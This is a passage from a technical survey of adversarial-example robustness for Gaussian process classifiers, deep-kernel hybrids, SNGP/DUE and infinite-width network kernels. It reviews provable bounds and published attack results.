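The best guarantee is impressive, but "confident" means different things in different rows. On an artificial task with eight features, the thresholds were 0.321 apart, which implies a confidence of about 54%. Neither the original nor the changed prediction would count as confident by the traffic-light standard. The percentile rule stops a designer from gaming the test by shrinking the latent function, but it can also count a change from one uncertain prediction to another as a confident misclassification. The pixel counts are therefore easier to compare between models for the same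 task than between tasks.

The method's bounds can be fairly tight. On the artificial task, the proven limit on how far changing one feature could move the latent mean was 0.220, and a brute-force search found a change of 0.144.

For another classifier of 0 and 1, Smith and colleagues proved that an attacker must change at least three pixels. The usual saliency map attack often failed because it pushed images away from the training data. The modified version described earlier found a confident misclassification that changed only five pixels, so the true minimum is three, four or five. Relying on the usual attack alone would have made the model seem much safer than it was.

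That model's settings came from maximum likelihood. Its five-pixel weakness contrasts with the 76-pixel guarantee in the table, although the two models may differ in other ways too. The contrast suggests that a designer who wants robustness should consider settings other than those that fit the training data best.

On the spam data set, the method could not rule out a confident misclassification from changing a single feature, for either the Gaussian process or logistic regression. The limits are pessimistic, so such an attack may not exist. But ordinary attacks had already caused many errors on the same data set, so the classifier is probably vulnerable. On a task with four measurements of banknotes, an attacker had to change at least two of them to cause a confident misclassification by the Gaussian process at some lengthscales. Logistic regression again had no guarantee.

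Adding inducing points can greatly weaken the proven limit. On a credit approval task with 14 features, four inducing points gave 80% accuracy, and changing one feature could move the latent mean by at most 1.88. The thresholds were 2.13 apart, so changing one feature could not move it from one to the other. Ten inducing points raised accuracy to 82%, but the limit for one feature rose to 70.8. The thresholds were then 1.33 apart, so the limit could no longer rule out a successful attack on one feature. Smith and colleagues give two reasons why the limit can weaken. With more inducing points, the calculation overestimates the possible change by more, and points that are closer together can produce a steeper latent mean.

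#### Why the mean is enough for this guarantee

The algorithm ignores the latent variance. In the 2023 journal version, Smith and colleagues argue that this is safe because including the variance would move predictions towards one half, so an attack would change the class probability by less.

That is not always true. If the latent mean stays at 1 while the variance falls from 99 to 0, the probit probability rises from 0.54 to 0.84. But the conclusion holds for confident misclassification. Whatever the variance, 95% confidence requires a latent mean at least 1.64 from zero, so an attacker must move the mean by at least 3.28 to switch the prediction from 95% confidence in one class to 95% confidence in the other. If a proof shows that changing three pixels cannot move the mean that far, then changing three pixels cannot cause this switch, however much it changes the variance.

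The journal version also lists the method's limitations. The method works only for two classes, for inputs within fixed ranges, and for kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs. Smith and colleagues developed it mainly for the RBF kernel and demonstrated it on one other, the exponential kernel. They used only Laplace's method and no more than about 30 inducing points. They describe the bound as "arguably still quite loose".

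### The stability of functions drawn from the posterior

The latent mean is an average over many plausible functions, and it can be steady even when the individual functions are not. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) gives an upper limit on the probability that a function drawn at random from the posterior drops by more than δ somewhere in a region around a test input x*.

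Checking inputs one at a time would not give this probability. If ten inputs are each safe with probability 0.85, independently of one another, the probability that all ten are safe is only 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. A region contains infinitely many inputs, but their function values are strongly correlated, and the theory of Gaussian processes makes use of this. The result is

probability ≤ exp(−η² / 2ξ)

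Here ξ is the largest variance of the difference f(x*) − f(x) for any x in the region, and η is δ minus both the largest drop in the posterior mean and an allowance for how much the functions vary across the region. The formula applies only if η is positive. For example, with δ = 1, a largest drop of 0.2, an allowance of 0.3 and ξ = 0.04, η is 0.5 and the probability is at most 0.044.

With the other quantities fixed, the allowance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of features that can change. Cardelli and colleagues therefore changed only small patches of each image in their MNIST experiments. Their kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide neural network with an adjustable number of layers.

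They also calculated the highest variance in the region around an image and divided it by the variance at the image itself. This ratio rose steadily as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 images, but fell quickly to a plateau as the number of layers rose from one to ten. They conclude that variance thresholds may work better with more data and worse with more complex networks.

The results cover one patch in each of three images, and they support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. When the highest variance in a region is close to the original, no attack there can raise the variance enough to trigger an alarm. A high ratio shows only that some input in the region has high variance, and an attacker can choose a different input.

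### The exact range of the class probability

The classifier averages over all the functions, so the probability of a drop in a random function does not directly give the classifier's prediction. Blaas and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest class probabilities that the classifier gives when each feature of an input changes by no more than a chosen amount. Patanè and colleagues later extended the method to regression, more kernels and sparse models.

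#### Limits on the mean and variance

An RBF kernel value is an exponential function of the squared distance between two inputs. Over a limited range, the exponential curve lies above any of its tangents and below the chord that joins its ends. The method replaces each kernel value with one of these lines. To get a lower limit on the mean, it uses a tangent for training points with positive weights and the chord for those with negative weights. The total is then a quadratic function with a separate term for each feature, so its minimum over a box is easy to find. Swapping the lines and taking the maximum gives the upper limit.

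The variance is harder to bound. It equals the prior variance minus a bowl-shaped function of the kernel values, so the highest variance is at the function's lowest point, which standard solvers can find. The lowest variance matters more against an attacker who wants low uncertainty, but finding it means finding the function's highest point within the allowed region, where there can be many local peaks. No fast exact method is known, so Patanè and colleagues compute a safe underestimate by solving 2N + 1 linear optimisation problems for N training points.

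#### From the mean and variance to a probability

Suppose that in some box the mean lies between 0.5 and 1.2, and the variance between 0.1 and 0.6. With the probit function, the probability of class +1 rises with the mean and, while the mean is positive, falls with the variance. The lowest possible value therefore combines the lowest mean with the highest variance, and the highest possible value does the opposite:

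lowest: Φ(0.5 / √1.6) = 0.65

highest: Φ(1.2 / √1.1) = 0.87

The probability stays above one half, so no attack within the box can change the label.

If the lowest mean is −0.5 instead, the label might change. When the mean is negative, the lowest probability of class +1 occurs at the lowest variance, because more variance would move the probability towards one half. This gives Φ(−0.5 / √1.1), or 0.32, so a wrong answer in this box has a confidence of at most 0.68. The box therefore cannot contain an HCLU example with 95% confidence, though it may still contain a mistake. Patanè and colleagues prove that the extremes follow the same rule for the logistic function.

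#### Branch and bound

These limits can be too wide because the lowest mean and the highest variance may occur at different inputs. Branch and bound narrows them by splitting the box and repeating the calculation on each part. Evaluating the model at any input in the box gives a probability that an attack can achieve, which bounds the worst case from the other side.

The table illustrates the method on the two-point example by searching for the highest confidence in class −1 for any input between 1 and 2. For simplicity, it uses the exact range of the mean and variance in each interval, while the real method uses safe limits on them.

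| Inputs | Most negative mean | Lowest variance | Upper limit on confidence in −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 2 | −1.42 | 0 | 0.922 |
| 1.5 to 2 | −1.42 | 0.151 | 0.907 |
| 1 to 1.25 | −1.30 | 0 | 0.903 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | −1.42 | 0.034 | 0.918 |

At an input of 1.4, the model's confidence is 0.908. This exceeds the upper limits for 1.5 to 2 and for 1 to 1.25, so the search can discard both intervals. The maximum confidence must lie between 0.908 and 0.918. Further splits would narrow this range to the true value, 0.909.

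Blaas and colleagues prove that the gap falls below any chosen tolerance after a finite number of splits. The user can stop early because the limits are valid at every stage.

With two classes, a defender who only wants to know whether an attack can change the label could check the sign of the latent mean and skip the variance, which takes the most computation. The variance matters for determining how confident a mistake can be.

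The same calculations could test a variance alarm. The search would discard every part of the box where the mean keeps the correct sign, then find a lower limit on the variance in the rest. If that limit were above the alarm's threshold, every label change in the box would set off the alarm. Patanè and colleagues do not report this test, which would be the most direct way to prove that variance gives a warning and would not require high confidence or a long move.

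### Adversarial examples that an attack missed

Patanè and colleagues compared their limits with GPFGS, a one-step attack on the latent mean from 2017. They tested one input from each of four data sets: an artificial two-dimensional task, spam with 11 features, images of the digits 3 and 8, and images of shirts and T-shirts. In the images, they allowed only a few important pixels to change.

Their method found adversarial examples in all four cases. GPFGS missed them on the artificial task and on the digits. On the clothing image, it changed the label but underestimated how far the probability could move. GPFGS did well only on spam, where the model was almost linear around the chosen email.

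GPFGS fails because it follows the gradient at the original input. On the artificial task, this gradient pointed away from the class boundary, so a larger step did not help. In the earlier experiments by Blaas and colleagues, GPFGS also failed on two images of digits, even when it could set the chosen pixels to any brightness. Low error rates under GPFGS, including some reported in 2017, are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

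The comparison is small, and GPFGS is a weak attack, so an attack with many steps and several starting points might have found the same examples. Blaas and colleagues also trained the digit models for these tests with only 10 or 20 steps of hyperparameter optimisation, and their results suggest that more training makes the predictions more stable.

The probability ranges can also guide an attack. Patanè and colleagues used them to rank pixels by their influence on the prediction. They compared this ranking with one from LIME, a tool that explains predictions with local linear approximations. On some of their six test images, an attacker following LIME's ranking had to change more than three times as many pixels as one following theirs. The changes to digits made some sense to a human eye. For example, the upper half of an altered 3 looked like an 8. On clothing, changing pixels at the edge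 of the image was enough for the attack to work.

### Inference method, training and sparse models

To compare whole models, Patanè and colleagues drew a box around each of 50 test inputs, allowing each feature to change by up to 0.1. They then calculated the difference between the highest and lowest class probability in each box. A smaller difference means more stable predictions.

Models that used expectation propagation were consistently more stable than those that used Laplace's method. On the artificial task and the digits, they were about five times more stable. The gap was smallest on spam.

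Blaas and colleagues also measured how far each approximation was from the result of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which they treated as the correct answer:

| Data set | Laplace's method | Expectation propagation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial, two-dimensional | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Spam | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 v 8 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

On spam, the approximations were almost equally accurate and also closest in stability. Both papers conclude that a more accurate posterior makes a Gaussian process more robust.

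The evidence fits that conclusion but may have another explanation, because Laplace's method tends to underestimate the size of the latent function. If model A's latent function is exactly twice as large as model B's, and both have negligible variance, their signs always agree and the two models have exactly the same adversarial examples. Yet a change to the input that lowers A's latent mean from 3 to 2.5 lowers its probability by only 0.005, while the same change lowers B's latent mean from 1.5 to 1.25 and its probability by 0.039. The model with the larger latent function therefore looks about eight times more stable at this distance from the boundary, but less stable close to it.

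Some of the fivefold difference could therefore come from the scale of the latent function. The two methods may also have led to different hyperparameters. Counting how many test inputs could change label, with the same hyperparameters for both methods, would show whether expectation propagation also leaves fewer adversarial examples. The current result is good evidence that expectation propagation's probabilities move less under attack.

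Predictions also became more stable as the number of hyperparameter optimisation steps increased from 10 to 40 and then 100. Blaas and colleagues contrast this with neural networks, where other researchers have found that robustness can conflict with accuracy. The marginal likelihood doesn't account for attacks, so the same trend isn't guaranteed on other data.

Patanè and colleagues tested three sparse approximations, varying the training set from 250 to 7,500 images and the number of inducing points from 100 to 500. With two of the approximations, more training data generally made predictions more stable, although one of the two became numerically unstable beyond 2,500 images. With the third, more data made predictions slightly less stable on digits and had no effect on clothing. The number of inducing points had little effect.

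That last result seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues, whose guarantees weakened quickly as they added inducing points. The two studies measure different things, and Smith and colleagues used far fewer points. Branch and bound also converges to the true range, while the slicing algorithm's limits get looser with every bump. Much of the weakening that Smith and colleagues saw may therefore come from the proof rather than from the classifier becoming less robust.

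### Dimension, data and the size of the change

The main obstacle to computing exact ranges is the number of features an attacker can change, because the number of splits grows exponentially with it in the worst case. Blaas and colleagues timed their method on a laptop, using images of the digits 3 and 8 reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. When each chosen pixel could change by up to 0.25 in either direction, the average time rose from under 5 seconds for a few pixels to almost 250 seconds for more than seven. With a limit of 0.125, ten pixels took only a few seconds.

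A guarantee for ten pixels does not cover an attack that changes all 196 slightly, as GPFGS normally does. The experiments tested pixels that an image-processing method marked as important, but an attacker could choose others. Smith and colleagues' method handles hundreds of features, but it does not limit how much each one changes, so it cannot certify small changes to every pixel either.

Larger training sets also make the calculation harder. For N training points and d features, calculating the highest variance involves d + 2N + Nd variables, and the amount of computation can grow with the cube of that number. With 1,000 training images and all 196 pixels free to change, there are nearly 200,000 variables. Sparse models reduce this number because N then counts only the inducing points. Having more than two classes adds another exponential increase in computation, because the method must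 divide up a latent space with one dimension for each class.

Regression takes much less computation, because Patanè and colleagues define a robust regression model as one whose mean stays within a chosen distance of its original value. The definition doesn't cover the variance, so a model would still count as robust if an attack widened or narrowed its error bars while barely changing the predicted value. A system that acts on the error bars would need a separate guarantee for them, which the method's limits on the variance could supply.

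Later researchers have looked for guarantees that don't require a search. In *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, Maeshima and Otsuka (2024) prove an upper limit on the probability that an adversarial example succeeds against Gaussian process classification. The limit depends on the size of the change to the input, the kernel, and the distance between the closest two training points with different labels, but not on the distribution of the data. They report that an experiment on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, confirmed the theory, and that changing the kernel's parameters changes the limit.

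It makes sense that the guarantee depends on the closest pair, because the latent mean can be very steep between two nearby points with opposite labels. A single mislabelled near-duplicate could therefore weaken the guarantee. A limit on the probability that an attack succeeds also gives a defender less information than an exact range, which shows whether an adversarial example exists near a particular input.

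*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) certifies performance on new data under attack for a simpler model, equivalent to Gaussian process regression with a linear kernel. Extending the certificates to classification would require handling the S-shaped likelihood, which leaves the posterior without an exact formula.

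## Gaussian processes combined with neural networks

The guarantees in the previous section cover small images, usually with only a few pixels that an attacker can change. Larger and more varied images are difficult for a Gaussian process even without an attacker. In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani give two reasons. An exact Gaussian process can handle only a few thousand training examples, far fewer than even small image collections contain. Simple kernels also represent images poorly, as in the earlier example of the shifted pen stroke.

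Inducing points help Gaussian processes handle large training sets. To measure similarity between images better, a hybrid network first uses a neural network to turn each image into a shorter list of numbers, called features. A Gaussian process then replaces the neural network's last layer and classifies the features.

### Distance between features

If h(x) is the list of features for image x, the kernel becomes

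k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|h(x) − h(x′)|² / 2ℓ²)

The formulas for the latent mean and variance keep the same form, but "near the training data" now means near in feature space. Deep kernel learning trains the network and the kernel together. In an early version, Hinton and Salakhutdinov first trained the network without labels and then fine-tuned it through the Gaussian process.

Bradshaw and colleagues train the whole model by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. The bound is the sum of the expected log probabilities of the training labels, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's approximate distribution at the inducing points and the prior. Gradients pass through the Gaussian process to the network's weights, so the network learns to place images of the same class close together.

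The labels therefore influence the variance much more than in a plain Gaussian process, because they shape the features, and the features determine which images count as close to the data. The training objective favors separating the known classes, but not keeping unfamiliar images away from familiar ones.

### A shorter path to another class

The earlier limit on how fast the latent standard deviation can change still holds, but it now applies to distances between features. With a prior variance of 1,

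|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ √(2 − 2k(x, x′)) ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| / ℓ

If the network can stretch distances by a factor of up to L, an image change of length δ can move the features by up to Lδ. Ten layers that each stretch distances by up to 1.5 times can together stretch them by a factor of up to about 58. The limit on the latent mean loosens by the same factor.

Suppose the network computes a single feature, and the Gaussian process has the two training points from the earlier example, at 0 and 1, with targets of +3 and −3. The model firmly places a test image with a feature of 0.1 in the positive class, with a variance of 0.0036. If an attack moves the feature to 0.9, the model is 99% confident in the negative class, with the same variance. This attack would require changing the input by 0.8 without the network, but by only 0.04 if the network stretches distances by a factor of 20.

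Any region of high variance between the two classes does not by itself stop an attack, because the model evaluates only the final image. The feature-space detector that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 had this weakness on CIFAR-10.

Stretching can also help the defender. If an attack moves the features only part of the way, into the gap between the classes, the variance may rise enough to give a warning. Both outcomes are geometrically possible, so experiments are needed to determine which one attacks produce.

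### The 2017 hybrid and its output rule

Bradshaw and colleagues compared three architectures built on the same convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole image. Architecture A feeds the network's output into a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Architecture B adds another layer before the softmax, to check whether extra depth alone would bring the same benefits as a Gaussian process. Architecture C is the hybrid, which uses a Gaussian process with one latent function per class.

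On MNIST, the hybrid used 100 features and 100 inducing points and reached 99.3% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for architecture A. Its advantage was largest when training data were scarce. On CIFAR-10, it was generally slightly more accurate than an ordinary 40-layer network. Bradshaw and colleagues could not train the CIFAR-10 hybrid from random weights, so they first trained the network with a softmax, then replaced the softmax with the Gaussian process.

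The hybrid turns its latent functions into probabilities with a rule called the robustmax. The class with the highest latent function gets probability 1 − β, and the other classes share β equally. The model averages this rule over its uncertainty about the latent functions. With β = 0.001, the value used on MNIST, confidence falls noticeably below 0.999 only when the distributions of two or more latent functions overlap.

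This makes confidence depend heavily on variance. In a two-class version with one latent function, and ignoring β, the confidence is

Φ( |mean| / √(variance + w) )

where w is the size of a white-noise term in the kernel. If w is 1, this is the probit formula. In the two-point example with targets of +1 and −1, the mean at 0.7 is −0.44 and the variance is 0.021. The confidence there is 67% if w is 1, but over 99% if w is 0. With a small w, an attack that ends in a region of low variance can produce a confident mistake even when the latent mean is modest.

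### One-step attacks on the hybrid

Bradshaw and colleagues first used the fast gradient sign method on MNIST. When they attacked each model directly, the hybrid's error rate rose much more slowly than the ordinary network's. They then tested both models on adversarial examples built using the ordinary network. The hybrid again did better, but it made more mistakes than when it was attacked directly.

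That result suggests that the direct attack was weak. An attacker with full access to the hybrid could also use the examples from the ordinary network, so a good white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a transferred one. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that the curved boundaries of the RBF kernel explain the weakness. A one-step attack moves the image away from its own class, and with a linear classifier this also moves it towards another class. With an RBF kernel, the step may lead to a region that belongs to no class in particular, where the model can still give the original label.

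More encouragingly, the entropy of the hybrid's predictions rose as the transferred changes grew, approaching 2.30 nats, its value when all ten digits are equally likely. A deeper ordinary network had about the same error rate on these examples, so the hybrid's main advantage was that it became less confident.

On CIFAR-10, the direct attack worked better against the hybrid. The smallest change in one test was about one brightness level out of 256 per pixel, and Bradshaw and colleagues describe both models as "very fragile". The hybrid still made fewer mistakes and generally had higher entropy. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that the features of these more complex images may not cluster neatly, so a single step is more likely to lead into another class.

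### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Bradshaw and colleagues also tried Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which normally uses the scores that a network computes before the softmax. The hybrid has no such scores, so the team calculated the score differences that would give the hybrid's probabilities under a softmax.

On MNIST, the attack failed on 381 of 1,000 images against the hybrid and on none against the ordinary networks. When it succeeded against the hybrid, the change to the image was on average 0.529 longer than for the ordinary network, with pixels running from −1 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the attack failed on 207 of 1,000 images against the hybrid and on none against the ordinary network. The successful changes were on average only 0.071 longer for the hybrid, with pixels running from 0 to 1, a difference equivalent to brightening a single pixel by about ten levels. For one photograph of an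 aeroplane, the change was 0.19 for the ordinary network and 0.32 for the hybrid.

The failed attacks do not prove that these images were safe. Bradshaw and colleagues used the attack's default settings and warn that tuning might make it stronger. The output rule may also have hindered the attack. When the latent functions barely overlap, the correct digit has a probability of about 0.999 and each of the others about 0.0001. A slight change to the image hardly affects these values, so the gradient is close to zero and gives the search little direction. An attack on the latent means would avoid this problem.

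The successful attacks did not produce confident mistakes, because the attack stops just past the decision boundary. On MNIST, the average log probability of the correct class was −0.828 for the hybrid and −0.718 for the ordinary network. The average probability of the correct class was therefore at least 0.44 and 0.49, which leaves an average of at most 0.56 and 0.51 for the wrong class. The experiment measures how hard it is to change the label, but it does not show whether HCLU examples exist for the hybrid. Bradshaw and colleagues report entropy instead of latent variance, so their results also do not show how well a variance alarm would work.

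### Digits from unfamiliar sources

Bradshaw and colleagues then tested the models trained on MNIST on three other sets of digits. ANOMNIST was the easiest. The digits in Semeion sometimes reach the edge of the image, and SVHN contains photographs of real-world digits. Each cell gives accuracy, then the average log probability of the correct digit, which would be −2.3 for a model that gave every digit the same probability.

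| Test images | Small network | Small hybrid | Deeper network | Deeper hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.0%, −0.04 | 99.3%, −0.04 | 99.6%, −0.02 | 99.4%, −0.04 |
| ANOMNIST | 78.1%, −1.13 | 83.1%, −0.82 | 88.9%, −0.46 | 86.7%, −0.86 |
| Semeion | 24.9%, −9.61 | 32.0%, −2.84 | 45.0%, −4.84 | 31.7%, −3.46 |
| SVHN | 30.4%, −4.69 | 27.6%, −2.15 | 37.1%, −2.84 | 23.2%, −2.60 |

On Semeion and SVHN, the hybrids have much better log probabilities than the small network, even where their accuracy is no higher. But the comparison is uneven because the hybrids' output rule gives every digit a probability of at least 0.00011. Their log probability therefore can't fall below −9.1 on any image, while the small network's average on Semeion is lower than that.

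The floor explains only part of the difference. If the small hybrid had been as confident as possible on every Semeion image, its 68% error rate would have given it an average log probability of about −6.2. It actually averaged −2.84, so it must have been much less confident on many of its mistakes. Lower confidence had drawbacks for the deeper hybrid, which was less accurate than the deeper network on all three unfamiliar sets and had a worse log probability on ANOMNIST.

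These images are unusual, but no one chose them to fool the model. They show that a hybrid can respond sensibly to accidental changes in its data, which is easier than responding to an attacker.

### Feature collapse

A hybrid model's uncertainty depends on its neural network giving unfamiliar images features unlike those of the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a common failure called feature collapse, in which the network maps both to the same region of feature space. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs can discard everything else about an image, so a truck may end up with the features of a cat. The Gaussian process receives only these features, so it cannot distinguish the truck from a cat.

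Something similar may happen with ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, a smaller hybrid with β fixed at 0.001 made slightly fewer errors than the matching ordinary network (22.3% compared with 23.1%). But its average log probability was worse, at −1.61 compared with −1.24, because it was too confident in some mistakes. When Bradshaw and colleagues learned β during training instead, it settled at about 0.04 and the log probability improved to −1.09. The larger β lowers the model's maximum confidence on every image, but does not help identify which images the model is likely to get wrong.

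Later researchers tried to fix the features themselves by limiting how much the network can shrink or stretch distances:

a |x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ b |x − x′|

*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains that too much shrinking causes feature collapse, and too much stretching lets a small change in the input move the features drastically. The lower limit, a, therefore helps with unfamiliar images, while the upper limit, b, matters more for adversarial examples.

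### SNGP, DUE and the limits on stretching

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It uses residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weights so that g stretches distances by at most a factor α. If α is below 1, the whole layer multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α.

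SNGP uses a Gaussian process as its output layer and approximates it with Laplace's method and random features. It computes its uncertainty in one pass through the network, whereas many rival methods need several. In a simple illustration from *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a 12-layer SNGP produced an uncertainty map close to that of an exact Gaussian process.

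DUE, from *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), is closer to the 2017 hybrid. It keeps the inducing points, adds the two-sided limit on distances, and needs no separate training stage for the network. DUQ, a related model without a Gaussian process, uses an RBF kernel to measure how close an image's features are to the centre of each class.

The limits on distance can be very loose in a deep network. According to *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (2023), the smallest and largest factors for a network with l layers are (1 − α)ˡ⁻¹ and (1 + α)ˡ⁻¹. For 12 layers, this gives:

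| Limit per layer, α | Smallest factor | Largest factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 86 |
| 0.9 | 0.00000000001 | 1,165 |

With α = 0.5, an image change of 1% of the lengthscale could move the features by 86% of a lengthscale. A network might not stretch distances that much in practice, but the limit allows it. Setting α to 0.1 gives useful limits, but each layer can then make only a small correction to its input.

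Convolutional networks also shrink images, which breaks the lower limit. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) shows that the common ways of shrinking them are equivalent to a distance-preserving step followed by discarding some values. Fine detail can then become indistinguishable from coarser patterns, which brings back feature collapse.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that spectral normalisation preserves the L2 distance, and that it is hard to choose a good distance for high-dimensional data.

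Even if the network preserved distances perfectly, variance would not be a good way to detect small attacks. If the upper limit b is small, a small image change can move the features only slightly, so the variance barely changes. The prediction may be robust, but not because of the variance. If b is large, the attacker may be able to move the features all the way to another class, where the variance is low again. Variance can help detect an attack only if the features end up far from those of the training data, and neither the upper nor the lower limit ensures that they do.

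### Attacks on the uncertainty of SNGP and DUE

In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) attacked SNGP, DUE and DUQ. They started with images that belong to none of the model's classes, such as letters shown to a model trained on digits. A good model should be uncertain about these images and reject them, and the attack tries to make it confident enough to answer.

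The attack changes the image in ten small steps to raise the probability of the class that the model already considers most likely. The attacker has full knowledge of the model. Zeng and colleagues counted a prediction as rejected if its confidence was below 90%. They tested MNIST-trained models on letters and CIFAR-10-trained models on the SVHN photographs of digits. For the letters, the small, medium and large attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For SVHN, the limits were 0.016, 0.031 and 0.063.

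| Model | Images | Rejected without attack | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNGP | Letters | 80% | 17% | 12% | 11% |
| DUE | Letters | 69% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DUQ | Letters | 98% | 78% | 48% | 40% |
| SNGP | SVHN | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| DUE | SVHN | 95% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| DUQ | SVHN | 100% | 72% | 13% | 4% |

SNGP's result on SVHN is the most striking. A change of 0.016, which is about four brightness levels out of 255 if pixels run from 0 to 1, lowered the rejection rate from 90% to 2% despite the spectral normalisation.

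DUE was much more robust on SVHN, but probably not as robust as the table suggests. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one allows, so a strong attack should never do worse with a larger limit. Yet DUE's rejection rate stayed at about 80% and was slightly higher under the large attack than under the medium one. The attack's search may have got stuck, perhaps because DUE estimates its predictions from random samples, which can make the gradients noisy. On one photograph of a 4, the medium attack raised DUE's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane from about 50% to over 90%.

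*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) also found that small changes quickly damaged DUQ's uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar images. It argues that models like DUQ are easier to attack than models that average many random predictions, because an attacker can compute the gradients of DUQ-like models directly.

HCLU starts from an image that the model classifies correctly, whereas Zeng and colleagues started from an unfamiliar image and made the model treat it as familiar, without needing to change the predicted class. They also measured confidence and entropy instead of latent variance. Their results show that, under attack, distance-preserving features do not reliably keep unfamiliar images away from the training data, but not how often an attack can turn a familiar image into a confident mistake.

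### Learned features in a simpler kernel

In 2026, Yadav and colleagues tested a simpler kind of learned feature, whose effect on robustness is easier to isolate. Their recursive feature machine starts with an ordinary kernel and replaces each input x with √M x, where M is a learned matrix. After each round of training, the method sets M to the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the training examples, where f is the current model. The next kernel therefore stretches the directions in which the model's output changes fastest and shrinks the others.

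These may also be the directions an attacker would choose. On the handwriting datasets KMNIST and QMNIST, the fixed kernel was more robust than the learned one at every attack size. On Fashion-MNIST, the two kernels were similarly robust. More rounds of feature learning reduced robustness in a test with the Laplacian kernel.

SVHN was an exception. Feature learning raised the accuracy of a Gaussian kernel there by 20 percentage points and made it more robust than any other model in the comparison. A fixed kernel that cannot classify the clean images has little accuracy to lose under attack, so the benefit of better features can outweigh the harm from the extra stretching.

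Yadav and colleagues also studied random-feature approximations, which SNGP uses in its output layer, but applied them to raw pixels. With a Gaussian kernel, robustness grew steadily with the number of random features. With a Laplacian kernel, models could appear robust because their gradients were misleading, and a gradient-free attack lowered their accuracy substantially. Tests of hybrids with random features should therefore include such an attack. Yadav and colleagues left the confidence of kernel models on adversarial examples to future work.

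### Gaussian processes from infinitely wide networks

Some Gaussian processes come from neural networks with no learned features. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of H units and random weights, with the variance of the output weights proportional to 1/H. Its output at any input is then the sum of H independent contributions and a random constant. By the central limit theorem, the joint distribution of the outputs at any finite set of inputs approaches a Gaussian as H grows, so the random network is a Gaussian process in the limit.

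Radford Neal established this result in the 1990s. Later researchers extended it to deep networks, by letting every layer become infinitely wide, and to convolutional networks, by letting the number of channels (parallel sets of filters) grow without limit. Waegemans (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Processes*, sets out the derivation. The kernel of each layer follows from the kernel K of the layer below:

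new K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)]

Here σ_b² and σ_w² are the variances of the random constants and weights, the latter before division by the width, and φ is the function that each unit applies to its input. The variables u and u′ are jointly Gaussian, with variances and covariance given by K. For the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the expectation is

√(K(x, x) K(x′, x′)) × (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

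where cos θ is the correlation between u and u′.

This kernel depends on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, whereas an RBF kernel depends only on the distance between them. The variance therefore does not return to a single prior value far from the data. The architecture fixes the kernel before training, so training on the labels cannot move images of the same class closer together as it does in a hybrid.

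*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) explains that the Gaussian process kernel of an infinitely wide network corresponds to training only the last layer. If gradient descent trains every layer, the predictions instead follow the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how similarly the network's outputs for two inputs change when its weights change slightly.

#### A convolutional example

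Waegemans used the fast gradient sign method to attack a Gaussian process, the infinite-channel version of a network with seven convolutional layers. The training data came from a set of 10,000 MNIST images. The Gaussian process classified 98.2% of clean test images correctly, about the same as finite versions of the network. When each pixel changed by up to 0.1, its accuracy stayed above 80%, while every other model fell below 60%.

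Some of that advantage came from limiting the training data. The Gaussian process was too slow for the full set of 60,000 images. When the finite networks were trained on the full set, they came closer to the Gaussian process, and two of them overtook it for changes above 0.2. The Gaussian process was about 50 times slower than the largest finite network.

The test that used only the digits 3 and 8 shows that a one-step attack can be misleading. With changes of up to 0.4, a finite network with 16 channels classified 747 images correctly, while the Gaussian process classified only one correctly. But the finite network's gradient was exactly zero on 714 images, so the attack had not changed them. The network was so confident that its probability no longer responded to small changes. Waegemans notes that low variance can cause the same problem in a Gaussian process, because it also flattens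 the probability.

Waegemans also measured how well confidence separated correct answers from mistakes on attacked images. For all ten digits, the Gaussian process did best for changes up to 0.2. With larger changes it did worse than the other convolutional models, and some scores fell below random guessing, meaning mistakes tended to have higher confidence than correct answers. Few answers were still correct by then, so these scores may not mean much. The thesis describes the HCLU attack but tests only the one-step attack, so it does not show whether a low-variance attack would succeed.

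Infinite width alone does not make a neural network robust. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) found that adversarial examples calculated from the neural tangent kernel (NTK) also fooled the corresponding trained wide networks, so the kernel captured the networks' weaknesses as well as their predictions.

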